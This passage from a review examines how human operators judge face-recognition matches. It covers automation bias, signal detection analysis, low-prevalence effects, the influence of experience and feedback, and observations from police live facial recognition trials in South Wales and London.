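| Less able to tell faces apart | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

An operator can come to accept nearly twice as many false matches because she has become too willing to accept matches or because she sees the faces less well, perhaps due to a poor camera. Telling her to be stricter will correct the first problem, but in the second case it will also make her reject more correct matches.

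### What a machine's answer does to human judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used these measures to study how seeing an answer first affects people's judgments. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland twelve pairs of faces on paper, and later excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for some volunteers and to a human for others. Only half the labels were correct.

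| Label | Correct matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

For the "same person" label, z(0.72) is about 0.58 and z(0.25) about −0.67, so d′ is roughly 1.25 and c is 0.05. The differences in d′ between the rows are small enough to be chance, so volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with a label as without one. But the two labels clearly produced different values of c, and volunteers needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled "same person". Fysh and Bindemann had found a similar effect earlier and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should have lowered d′.

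Volunteers accepted 25 of every 100 false matches labelled "same person", while people who saw no label accepted 19, so roughly three-quarters of these mistakes would probably have happened without the label. An investigator who attributed every wrongly accepted alert to automation bias would greatly overestimate its effect, at least with labels like these.

Volunteers' stated trust did not predict how much the labels influenced their answers. Before the test, 18% of those asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they did not trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Yet labels from people and labels from computers shifted answers by nearly the same amount.

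The effect grows when faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions on human*, repeated the test with 150 people and, for some of them, digitally added a face mask to one photograph in each pair. Without masks, participants accepted 21% of mismatched pairs as the same person when the pairs were labelled "same person" and 16% when they were labelled "different people". With masks, they accepted 33% and 13%. The difference in response bias (c) between the two labels rose from 0.21 to 0.45.

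Participants who saw masked faces were less accurate but just as confident. They were relying more on the system, apparently without noticing. A hood, a scarf or poor street lighting could have a similar effect on a van operator. The system would then influence the operator most on the alerts that are hardest to check.

### Working with an accurate system

Carragher and Hancock built simulated systems from a real algorithm's results, because labels that are right half the time cannot show how people treat a system reliable enough to follow. The algorithm had judged all 168 pairs in their test correctly, so they introduced errors. In the first four experiments, they reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail.

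| Experiment | Accuracy of the system | What the researchers varied or added |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 97.6% | Participants saw only "same" or "different" |
| 1b | 97.6% | They also saw a similarity score |
| 2a | 92.9% or 54.8% | They knew the system's accuracy |
| 2b | 92.9% or 54.8% | They did not know its accuracy |
| 3 | 90.5% | The system failed on pairs that people find easy or on pairs they find hard |

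Participants recruited online in the UK judged 84 face pairs alone, then another 84 with the system's answers. A control group judged both sets alone. In experiment 1a, 53 people raised their accuracy from 75.5% to 83.5% with the system's help, while the control group stayed at 75%. In experiment 1b, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.6% with the system's help. Across the five experiments, people improved when they worked with a system that was right more than 90% of the time, but on average they never did as well as the system alone.

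In experiment 1a, the system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while participants who saw its answers made about 14. Even if they copied both of the system's mistakes, they must have made the other 12 or so by overruling correct answers. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 97.6% of the time, so this was disuse of the system on a large scale.

The same people also followed some of the system's mistakes. When it answered "same" for two different people, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points from the unaided level, compared with less than 3 points in the control group. This estimate comes from only two pairs. In one condition of Experiment 3, the system failed only on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly, which made its errors easier to catch. Participants still often failed to correct them.

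In principle, a person and a system can do better together than either does alone. If their judgements are independent and each one's evidence is weighted by its reliability, their combined sensitivity (d′) is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. In experiment 1a, participants had a d′ of 1.67 alone and the system had 3.96, so the ideal team would reach 4.30. The aided participants reached 2.34. Someone who sees only "same" or "different" cannot reach the ideal, because they cannot tell how strong the system's evidence is, but accepting every answer would have given participants a d′ of 3.96.

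Participants who were better at matching faces gained about as much from the system as others did. The system helped most with the pairs that people found hardest, perhaps because participants deferred to it more on those pairs, or because there was more room for improvement. A later study by Carragher and colleagues found that people who were generally more inclined to trust automation tended to perform better when aided.

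### Confidence and time pressure

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people in the United States on 78 pairs of faces, which disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered "same" or "different" and rated their answer as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw the system's answer and made a final choice. Recording their own judgement first makes deference to the system easier to see. Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs.

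Average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, again well below the system's own. Participants changed 1,513 wrong answers to the system's correct one and only 138 correct answers to its wrong one. But more than half of their roughly 3,500 initial wrong answers stayed wrong.

Confidence strongly affected who switched.

| Confidence in the first answer | Switched to the system's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
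|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probable | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definite | 6.7% | 6.7% |

These are shares of all first answers at each level of confidence, including those that already agreed with the system, so participants who disagreed with it switched at a higher rate. At every level, participants switched about as often to wrong answers as to right ones. They seem to have decided mainly by how sure they felt, which is the balance of trust and self-confidence that Lee found in his pasteurisation plant.

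Participants' confidence was only a modest guide to their accuracy. First answers they called definite were right 73.9% of the time, and guesses were right 57.1% of the time. Someone who keeps every definite answer when it conflicts with a system that is right on 92.3% of pairs will usually be wrong, but will catch the error in the rare cases when the system is wrong.

Time pressure made people rely on the system more. They changed 17.7% of their answers when they had seen the faces for 2 seconds and 14.8% when they had seen them for 10. With the system's help, accuracy rose from about 63% to 77.6% after 2 seconds of viewing and from about 68% to 79.8% after 10, which narrowed the gap from about five percentage points to two. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance.

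Hua and colleagues had expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's mistakes. On pairs where the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level after 2 seconds, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two system errors in each time condition, too few to settle the question. The faces also did not reappear with the system's answer, whereas a van operator can look again at the two images after an alert, if only briefly.

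### Telling people how accurate the system is

Telling people how often a system is right might keep them from following it too much or too little. Barragan and colleagues tested this with masked faces in a second study of 497 people, telling some that the algorithm was 65% accurate and others that it was 95% accurate. Its answers were actually correct half the time, as in the first study. The gap in c between "same person" and "different people" labels was 0.16 for people told 65% and 0.25 for those told 95%, compared with 0.45 in the first study, which gave no accuracy figure. The researchers concluded that reminding people that algorithms make errors reduces the algorithms' influence. Only the fall to 0.16 was statistically significant, and it comes from comparing two separate studies.

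The participants received no feedback, but many lost trust during the test. At the start, 69% said they would trust an algorithm to identify someone. Afterwards, 53% of those who had read the 95% figure and 45% of those who had read the 65% figure said so. They had probably noticed how often the labels disagreed with what they saw. The loss of trust was justified here, but comparing a system's labels with their own judgment could also lead operators to doubt a system that is more accurate than they are.

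Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming in a face*, ran a more direct test, giving 94 university students 192 face pairs in four blocks. In one block the students worked alone. In the others they believed they were using three different AI systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. All the answers came from one system that was right on about 93% of the pairs. Performance did not differ significantly between the three supposed systems. Compared with working alone, students did significantly better with the system they thought was 95% accurate and with the one of unknown accuracy, but the improvement with the supposedly 70% accurate one narrowly missed significance.

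Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with a wrong answer, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the stated figure on how often students accepted errors. Students did much worse on these pairs than on the others. This is probably partly because they deferred to the system, but pairs that a real system gets wrong may also be harder for people.

The evidence that telling people a system's accuracy rate changes their behaviour is therefore weak, and neither study found that it made them significantly more accurate. People may partly work out a system's quality for themselves. According to Kokje and colleagues' summary of Carragher and Hancock's results, participants relied more on the accurate system than on the poor one even when nobody had told them which they were using.

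Showing the similarity score, another possible remedy, helped little in a further experiment by Kokje and colleagues. In it, 75 people saw the system's answer either alone or with a similarity percentage, which improved performance by 1.13% overall. The percentage helped when the system was right but not when the system was wrong, and it made people more certain of their decisions. An operator who sees a high score beside an alert may likewise become more confident without getting better at spotting a false match.

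### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder errors

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which pairs the machine would get wrong. Real operators, however, see only false alerts that have passed a threshold, and Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people can spot those errors. They ran almost nine million comparisons on photographs of 2,087 people, using four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that would produce one false match in every 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million comparisons of different people.

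These thresholds divide false matches into three bands. The lowest contains pairs that would pass the loosest threshold but fail the next one. For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band and added three pairs that showed the same person, for a total of 12. Each of the 801 volunteers judged one algorithm's 12 pairs on a tablet, without a time limit, using a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. An answer of "not sure" counted as "different".

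| Security band (false match rate) | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Medium (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The middle percentage follows from the published d′ and c. Most of the decline came between the medium and higher bands, where sensitivity dropped sharply. According to the paper's discussion, detection rates fell by more than half, but the results show a fall from about 91% to 79%. The share of false matches that people missed did more than double.

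Raising the match threshold removes false matches between people who look only moderately alike and leaves those with the closest resemblance. Algorithms and people judge faces differently, but their judgments overlap enough that pairs with very high scores tend to look alike to a person too. The remaining false matches are therefore harder to catch, even though the operator is no less skilled.

The overlap varies between algorithms. In the higher band, volunteers accepted about 29% of one algorithm's false matches but only about 17% of those from each of two others, according to the published d′ and c. A police force that compared the algorithms on technical accuracy alone would miss this difference in how easily people catch their errors. But each figure depends on just three pairs of faces, so a few unusually good lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

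Newer algorithms may have the same effect as stricter thresholds. Edakoth and colleagues cite *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (Clothier, Michalski and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that new algorithms can make human review harder. A better algorithm can run at a stricter threshold without missing many more true matches, so it can leave the reviewer with fewer but closer lookalikes.

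A strict threshold can still be a good choice. Take as an example a million comparisons of different people, assuming that the volunteers' results hold for all false matches in each band and that pairs above the highest band are no harder to judge than those within it.

| False match rate at the threshold | False matches by the algorithm | Accepted by the reviewer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
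| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 11 | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 2 | 79% |

At the strictest setting, reviewers catch a smaller share of the algorithm's false matches, but far fewer innocent people are wrongly matched by both the algorithm and the reviewer. A police force that raises the threshold would go wrong only if it assumed that reviewers would still catch the same share of errors.

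Live police systems probably use much stricter settings than those tested in this experiment. With a watchlist of 18,000 faces, a false alert for one in 1,000 passers-by corresponds to one false match in about 18 million comparisons. The rates are not strictly equivalent, because the experiment used better photographs than street cameras produce. But Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse at stricter settings than the experiment could test, because a larger database contains more close lookalikes.

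The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. The calculation in the previous section assumed a more capable operator, who accepts 90% of correct alerts and 15% of false ones. If the operator instead accepts 67% of correct alerts and 21% of false ones, and 95% of the system's alerts are correct, an alert the operator rejects still has an 89% chance of being correct. Rejecting it would be sensible only if a wrong stop did about eight times as much harm as a correct stop did good. The 67% may be too low, because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which could have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

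The volunteers did not know what the algorithms had concluded, so the experiment measured their ability to match faces, not their deference to the algorithms. A real operator knows that the system has already found a match. If that knowledge lowered c by 0.11, as the "same person" label did in Howard and colleagues' experiment, the 21% would become about 25%. The increase could be larger, because labels had more effect when faces were masked, and close lookalikes are also difficult to judge.

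### From volunteers to operators

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were untrained volunteers. Specialist facial examiners do better than untrained people, and Edakoth and colleagues expect them to catch more false matches. The passport officers' results give less reason to expect that ordinary professional experience helps. Many operators fall between the volunteers and the specialists, with some training in comparing faces but not enough time for a detailed examination.

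The tests also lasted only about 10 to 22 minutes on average, too short for long-term habits to form. In most of them, half the pairs showed different people, whereas the precision of real alerts varies widely. A database search can also return a list of candidates rather than a single pair, and Carragher and Hancock cite a study by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list grew longer.

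Wrong answers had no consequences for anyone in these experiments. Carragher and Hancock paid participants £2.50 for completing the task, and Kokje and colleagues neither rewarded good performance nor penalised bad performance. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they have an incentive to be accurate, and that they make fewer face-matching errors when errors have consequences. Police operators may therefore look more carefully than these participants.

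## Experiments on experience: practice, feedback and rare errors

An operator of a precise system usually meets a false alert after a long series of correct ones. Most face-matching experiments mix right and wrong answers from the start, so participants soon have a chance to see the system fail. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, came closer to the operator's situation by including no wrong answers until the last third of a session.

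### A run of correct labels

Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments, each with 30 students at the University of Kent. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The "unresolved" label stood for travellers whom a passport gate cannot match to their document. Throughout two of the experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". The researchers told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong.

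The remaining group was also told to check, but saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, only among the last 70. During the first 70 pairs, they saw after each answer whether it was right. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was with wrong labels than with right ones.

| Group | Pairs showing the same person | Pairs showing different people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore the labels | 9 | 8 |
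| Told to check each pair | 18 | 22 |
| Told to check, after 140 pairs without a wrong label | 25 | 39 |

The students who had seen only reliable labels were the most likely to follow a wrong one, and they were not measurably more accurate than the other groups on correctly labelled pairs. The students who saw wrong labels from the start and were told to check rejected nearly a quarter of the correct labels. Fysh and Bindemann suspect that a few obviously wrong labels early on had made them wary.

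The 39-point fall is a rough estimate based on 30 answers, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the last 70 pairs. Across all wrongly labelled pairs, the students with the error-free start did significantly worse than those who had tried to ignore the labels. The fairer test of the effect of experience is to compare them with students who had the same instructions but saw errors throughout, and they did not do significantly worse than that group. The error-free start also came with feedback, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

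Students in the group with the error-free start may have learned to expect a match as well as to trust the labels. On pairs of different people marked "unresolved", where they had no answer to follow, their accuracy was 40%, compared with 63% and 69% in the other two groups. The feedback had shown them, 65 times out of 70, that the faces belonged to the same person. The two lessons are hard to tell apart in live face recognition because every alert proposes a match, so an operator who learns that alerts are usually right also learns that the two faces on the screen usually belong to the same person.

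### Trust that grows without feedback

Carragher and colleagues measured trust before and after people used a face-matching system. The 160 participants, all in the United States, judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with the system's answers. They knew that the system was right 95% of the time, and it made two mistakes in those 40 pairs. Participants saw three worked examples beforehand, including one error, but received no feedback during the test.

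Average trust in the system rose from 7.46 to 7.78 out of 10, and participants' confidence in their own ability to match faces rose from 5.90 to 6.26. Trust exceeded self-confidence by about 1.5 points both before and after the session. If people decide whether to rely on a machine by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, as Lee found in his pasteurisation plant, the session gave participants little new reason to defer to the system.

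Of the 30 people who had said they did not trust the system to help them, 14 said afterwards that it had helped. Only 6 of the 130 who had trusted it said it had not helped. This suggests that using an accurate system leads some doubters to trust it, but a person can find a system helpful without trusting it. Some of the 30 may also have been undecided when they first answered.

Participants had to notice the system's errors for themselves. Carragher and colleagues compared how people judged the difficult pairs with and without the system's wrong answer on the screen.

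| Participants | Correct out of 2 without the system's answer | Correct out of 2 with its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the system | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Did not trust it | 1.57 | 1.33 |

Participants who trusted the system accepted nearly half of its errors, while those who did not trust it accepted about a third. Anyone who accepted both errors would have thought the system had made none. Trust can therefore rise partly because errors go unnoticed, and people who already trust a system notice fewer of them. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant and was based on two pairs per person.

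Trusting the system still helped, because it was so rarely wrong. With its help, the typical participant who trusted it got four more pairs right out of 40, while the typical sceptic got two and a half more. In Barragan and colleagues' study, participants lost trust without feedback when half the labels were wrong, but two errors in 40 may be too few to stop trust from growing.

Accuracy scores also revealed little about how much participants deferred to the system. Thirty-seven participants scored exactly 95%, the same as the system alone. Eight of them had accepted every answer it gave, while another eight had corrected both of its errors but overruled two of its correct answers. A supervisor who saw only the scores could not tell these two groups apart. Fifteen participants made no mistakes, so a person can use the system's correct answers and still reject its wrong ones, at least with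 faces that were fairly easy to compare.

### Why people miss what is rare

Papesh and Goldinger tested whether people overlook mismatches because mismatches are rare. According to Medical Xpress (2014), their volunteers each judged more than 200 pairs of photographs, comparing recent photographs with student ID photographs taken up to seven years earlier. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that the volunteers missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs were. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs when people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons.

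People might miss rare mismatches because they stop looking too soon, or because they accept a weaker resemblance as a match. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) concluded from earlier work that face-matching experiments support the second explanation and have consistently failed to find evidence for the first. In signal detection terms, response bias (c) becomes negative, meaning that people tend to answer "same person".

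A person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should in fact change standard in this way. Let m be the share of pairs that are mismatches. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best response bias is:

c = ln[m / (1 − m)] / d′

When m is one half, the best c is zero. As mismatches become rarer, the logarithm becomes more negative. The table applies the formula to the operator from the earlier signal detection example, who starts with a d′ of 2.

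| Share of pairs that are mismatches | Best c | Matches accepted | Mismatches accepted | All decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | −1.1 | 98% | 54% | 7% |
| 5% | −1.5 | 99% | 68% | 4% |
| 1% | −2.3 | over 99.9% | 90% | 1% |

If this operator kept c at zero when only 10% of pairs were mismatches, 16% of her decisions would still be wrong. Lowering c more than halves her total errors, but she then misses over three times as many of the mismatches. The predicted miss rate of 54% is close to what Papesh and Goldinger observed, so a high miss rate doesn't prove that an operator is careless.

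The calculation changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. When 10% of comparisons are mismatches, an operator who considers accepting a mismatch nine times as bad as rejecting a match has no reason to lower c.

At a precision of 95%, 5% of the alerts an operator sees are false. Closer lookalikes make the problem worse because they lower d′, and a lower d′ calls for a larger change in c. Edakoth and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.24 for the false matches that remained at their strictest thresholds. At that value, the formula implies that the operator should accept about 96% of false alerts.

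When precision is low, correct alerts are rare. Weatherford and colleagues showed some participants pairs that were 90% mismatches and found that these participants wrongly rejected more of the true matches. *You shall not pass*, an earlier experiment, found that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even at a ratio of 80 to 20. An operator on a street where only 15% of alerts are correct may therefore come to dismiss wanted people. If the van then moves to a place where nearly all alerts are correct, the same operator may start to accept lookalikes.

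### Feedback can teach the wrong lesson

Feedback often helps people learn in ordinary face-matching tests. When one kind of pair is rare, however, people also learn from feedback how rare it is. The introduction to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2018 face-matching study in which Papesh and colleagues found the low-prevalence effect only when participants received feedback. It also describes sorting tasks in which people without feedback did the opposite, counting more borderline cases as members of the rare category. They may have begun to doubt their own standard when they found so few examples.

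Kokje and colleagues tested how people judge pairs of faces when mismatches are rare, giving them an AI system's help but no feedback. The 78 participants judged three sets of 40 pairs, containing 50%, 10% and 5% mismatches. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the sets, but participants leaned clearly towards answering "same person" in the two sets with few mismatches. People can therefore pick up the imbalance without feedback, perhaps from the AI's answers. The experiment was a weak test of how many mismatches people miss, because those two sets contained only four and two mismatches, and each set used different faces.

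The professionals in Weatherford and colleagues' experiments responded to the proportion of mismatched pairs just as other people did. The researchers recruited security guards, police officers, border officers and bar staff who checked identity documents at work, along with people who did not. In the two larger experiments, with 704 and 1,462 participants, each person judged 100 pairs, comparing a short video of someone turning their head with a passport photograph. Mismatches made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. Some participants received no feedback, some learned after each answer whether they had been right, and others also had to look at the faces again.

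Bar staff were no less prone to miss rare mismatches, although Weatherford and colleagues had expected them to be because they probably see more fake IDs than other security workers. Professionals and non-professionals showed the low-prevalence effect to the same extent, and no kind of feedback reliably removed it. When mismatches or matches were rare, feedback contributed to the change in people's standard for calling a pair a match. People seem to have been affected more by what they had seen in the last few minutes than by years of experience at work, although the researchers suggest that professionals may treat an experiment as separate from their job.

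These findings complicate the case for telling operators how each street encounter ended. Operators need these reports to discover false alerts, but on a precise system almost every report will confirm the match, so operators will learn to expect a match.

Researchers have tried using feedback to counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe search experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues inserted short periods with many targets and gave feedback only then. Observers became more willing to report a target and remained so when targets were rare again. Other researchers succeeded by exaggerating how many targets people had missed. Such methods look less promising for faces. Weatherford and colleagues report that people went on accepting rare mismatches despite extra time to reconsider, warnings about errors and short periods with many mismatches. A force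 therefore cannot assume that mixing in a few false alerts as tests will keep operators alert.

### A system that is always right

Mueller and colleagues studied what happens when mismatches are rare and the system makes no errors. Londoners judged 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 were mismatches. They knew that about a tenth of the pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been right more than 99.9% of the time in earlier tests. For each pair, they answered once before seeing the system's result and once after. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, while another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

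The two groups improved about equally with the system's help. Nobody scored 100%, although copying all the system's answers would have achieved that. The groups differed in response bias. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to answer "same person", even when answering before they saw the system's result for a pair. Their bias changed quickly and levelled off about halfway through the session. Among participants who saw scores, bias changed more slowly and by less.

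A system's past answers might therefore influence how people look at new faces. But another 111 people, who judged the same pairs without a system, were about as inclined to answer "same person" as those who saw only "match" or "mismatch". People may already have had this bias, and the scores may have helped to reduce it while the plain answers left it unchanged.

Participants who saw scores were also more careful when a pair scored close to the threshold, changing their confidence less than when the system's result was clear. Participants without scores adjusted their confidence equally for all pairs, which made them overconfident about the pairs that were hardest for the system. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing scores for this reason. Their experiment could not test whether scores help people catch a false match, because the system never produced one. When Kokje and colleagues'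 system was wrong, its similarity percentages did not help participants.

Mueller and colleagues also asked the group without scores ten questions about trust in AI. The replies did not predict how far people followed the system. Carragher and colleagues did find such a link, but they asked about trust in the particular system participants were about to use.

### Hours at the screen

The review *Understanding face matching* reports that people can also become worse at spotting mismatches over a long session, while their accuracy on matches stays largely stable. Sleep loss also particularly affects accuracy on mismatches. In a 2015 study that Carragher and colleagues cite, Alenezi and colleagues found that neither enforced rest nor switching desks kept accuracy from declining.

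When accuracy declines on only matches or only mismatches, the cause is usually a loss of sensitivity as well as a change in bias. If an operator still accepts 84% of matches but the share of mismatches she accepts rises from 16% to 31%, her sensitivity (d′) falls from 2 to about 1.5 and her bias (c) falls from 0 to −0.25.

Laboratory sessions are short compared with a working day. In Weatherford and colleagues' survey, security workers whose job included checking documents spent an average of three and a half hours per shift on it. Fysh and Bindemann cite guidance from Frontex, the European border agency, that allows one officer to watch up to seven passport gates at once. An officer near the end of such a shift may be tired, busy and used to seeing genuine travellers, all of which make an impostor easier to miss.

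The decline also makes experiments on trust harder to interpret. A participant who accepts more wrong answers late in a session may have come to trust the system, learned that mismatches are rare, or grown tired. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment with the error-free start, all the wrong labels came in the final third, so tiredness may account for part of the result. To separate these causes, researchers would need a group that did the same amount of work and received the same feedback but encountered system errors throughout.

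### Years in the job

Most studies of professionals give little evidence that practice makes people better at comparing faces, so experience may not make operators less dependent on a system or better able to catch its errors. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office, who had worked there for an average of more than eight years. Students walked up to the officers' desks, and each officer compared the student with a photograph on a laptop. The officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of genuine ones.

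This test was easier than the real job in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers chose each "impostor" from just 17 people of the same sex. In a later test with pairs of photographs, officers took much longer than students to decide but had a small advantage in only one of four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could be due to chance.

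Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of these tests. White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right, so years of practice may teach them little. However, the correlations were based on about 30 officers or fewer, which is enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship. Weatherford and colleagues analysed 403 professionals and also found no significant link between years of experience and the share of mismatches people accepted. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh tested more than 800 notaries, who check identities before witnessing documents. According to Mueller and colleagues, the notaries performed no better than untrained people.

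Two studies found that passport staff were better than novices at comparing photographs. Weatherford and colleagues describe the first, in which Towler and colleagues tested 204 participants. Mueller and colleagues describe the second, in which Wirth and Carbon studied German passport officers and found that those with longer service did worse. Mueller and colleagues suggest that initial training may explain the officers' advantage. If so, the advantage could fade over the years, or recent recruits could have had better training than their longer-serving colleagues. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, or show whether any individual officer got worse, because it compared different officers at one point in time.

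These tests measured how well professionals compare faces, not how far they defer to a system. Only one result from Weatherford and colleagues concerns the effect of working with technology. In a test taken without digital aids, professionals who used such aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more of the mismatches than those who did not. One explanation is that relying on a machine weakens people's own checking. But only about 60 people used digital aids, and the aids ranged from tools for examining watermarks to software that searched police photographs. Employers may also give such tools to staff whose work differs in other ways. The result justifies studying long-term users of match systems, but it does not show that the systems make them careless.

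### Professionals who work from a computer's list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people who used face recognition every day. When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches for existing passport holders who look similar, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. Staff then review a list of eight candidates. The researchers took lists from a real search of more than a million photographs and added an earlier photograph of the applicant to half of them. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

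| Group | Number tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers checked about 60 such lists on a normal day but did no better than people who had never seen one. Length of service made no measurable difference, although individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialists had more training, spent more time on detailed comparisons and worked alongside other experts. They picked the wrong person less often but overlooked the right one as often as the others. The study cannot show which part of their background helped, because it included only seven specialists and they may have been informally selected for their talent at the task.

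Genuine matches were also far more common in the test than they are at work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If each fraudulent application put one true match on a list, a reviewer who checked 60 lists a day would see a true match about once every seven working days. The low-prevalence effect would then lead reviewers to overlook true matches, as it would lead analysts whose searches seldom return the right person to do.

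Fingerprint examiners face a similar task, and one experiment shows that a computer's ranking can influence them. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe how Dror and colleagues obtained lists of similar prints from a fingerprint database in 2012 and shuffled them before passing them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

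Examiners who use such lists daily have good reason to expect the best candidate at the top, and their behaviour is consistent with having learned where to look from years of useful rankings. However, the experiment cannot show that they learned this from experience, because it had no comparison group of people new to the database. A newcomer who knows that the computer puts the most similar print first might do the same.

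Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public, all newcomers to face matching, a security camera image of a robbery suspect and three candidate faces. The participants did not know that all three candidates were innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the faces supposed confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the suspect, at 4.21, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. Yet the score did not affect whom they chose. Among those who identified someone, 34.5% picked the candidate with a score of 98 and 33.6% picked the one with a score of 84.

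In a separate task, a claim that a candidate had committed similar crimes did affect the choice. Participants who identified anyone picked that candidate 51.2% of the time. Scores may influence people less than claims about a candidate's past, but the race of the suspects and candidates also differed between the two tasks. Only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item attention check, so many may have barely noticed the scores. Each person did only one search with scores, which is far too little practice to learn whether a high score deserved trust.

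The other recent experiments share this limitation. Kokje and colleagues (2026) tested students and members of the public in single sessions. Weatherford and colleagues' last experiment included 120 police officers, but the officers compared faces without a match system. Carragher and colleagues (2024) called for research on professionals who already use these systems, and Mueller and colleagues called for a study with police and border staff.

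None of these researchers followed the same operators of a match system for weeks or months. Such a study would be hard to carry out on a precise system. In a year when the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts, most operators would have met one or none, too few to show how their responses changed. For passport staff, White and colleagues suggested getting round this problem by inserting known matches into the lists that staff review at work. For live face recognition, researchers could insert known false alerts and, if an operator accepted one, step in before an officer approached anyone. They could then compare operators' decisions in the first week with those made months later, to see whether a long run of correct alerts had changed their decisions.

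## Field observation and interviews: police operators at work

Participants in laboratory studies compare faces without the risk that the person will walk away before they decide. The most detailed observations of police operators under real conditions come from two trials of live face recognition, one by South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018 and one by the Metropolitan Police in London from 2016 to 2019. Both forces used software from the Japanese company NEC that produced far more false alerts than current police systems do. The trials are therefore a poor guide to today's accuracy, but they show what officers did with alerts when they had to decide quickly.

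Academics evaluated each trial. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covered the Welsh trial and was funded through the force. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covered the last six of London's ten deployments and had outside funding. Fussey and colleagues later combined both sets of observations.

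### Inside the van

A van usually held two operators, in radio contact with several officers on the street. Police in London used one site at a time, while South Wales Police often sent three vans to a large event. When an alert sounded, one operator sometimes looked for the person in the crowd while the other described the face on the screen. Operators said they compared the eyes, nose, mouth, jawline and hairline. Some also considered the offence listed on the watchlist, although it has no bearing on whether two faces match. If they accepted the alert, they radioed a description to the street team, who stopped the person and checked documents or fingerprints.

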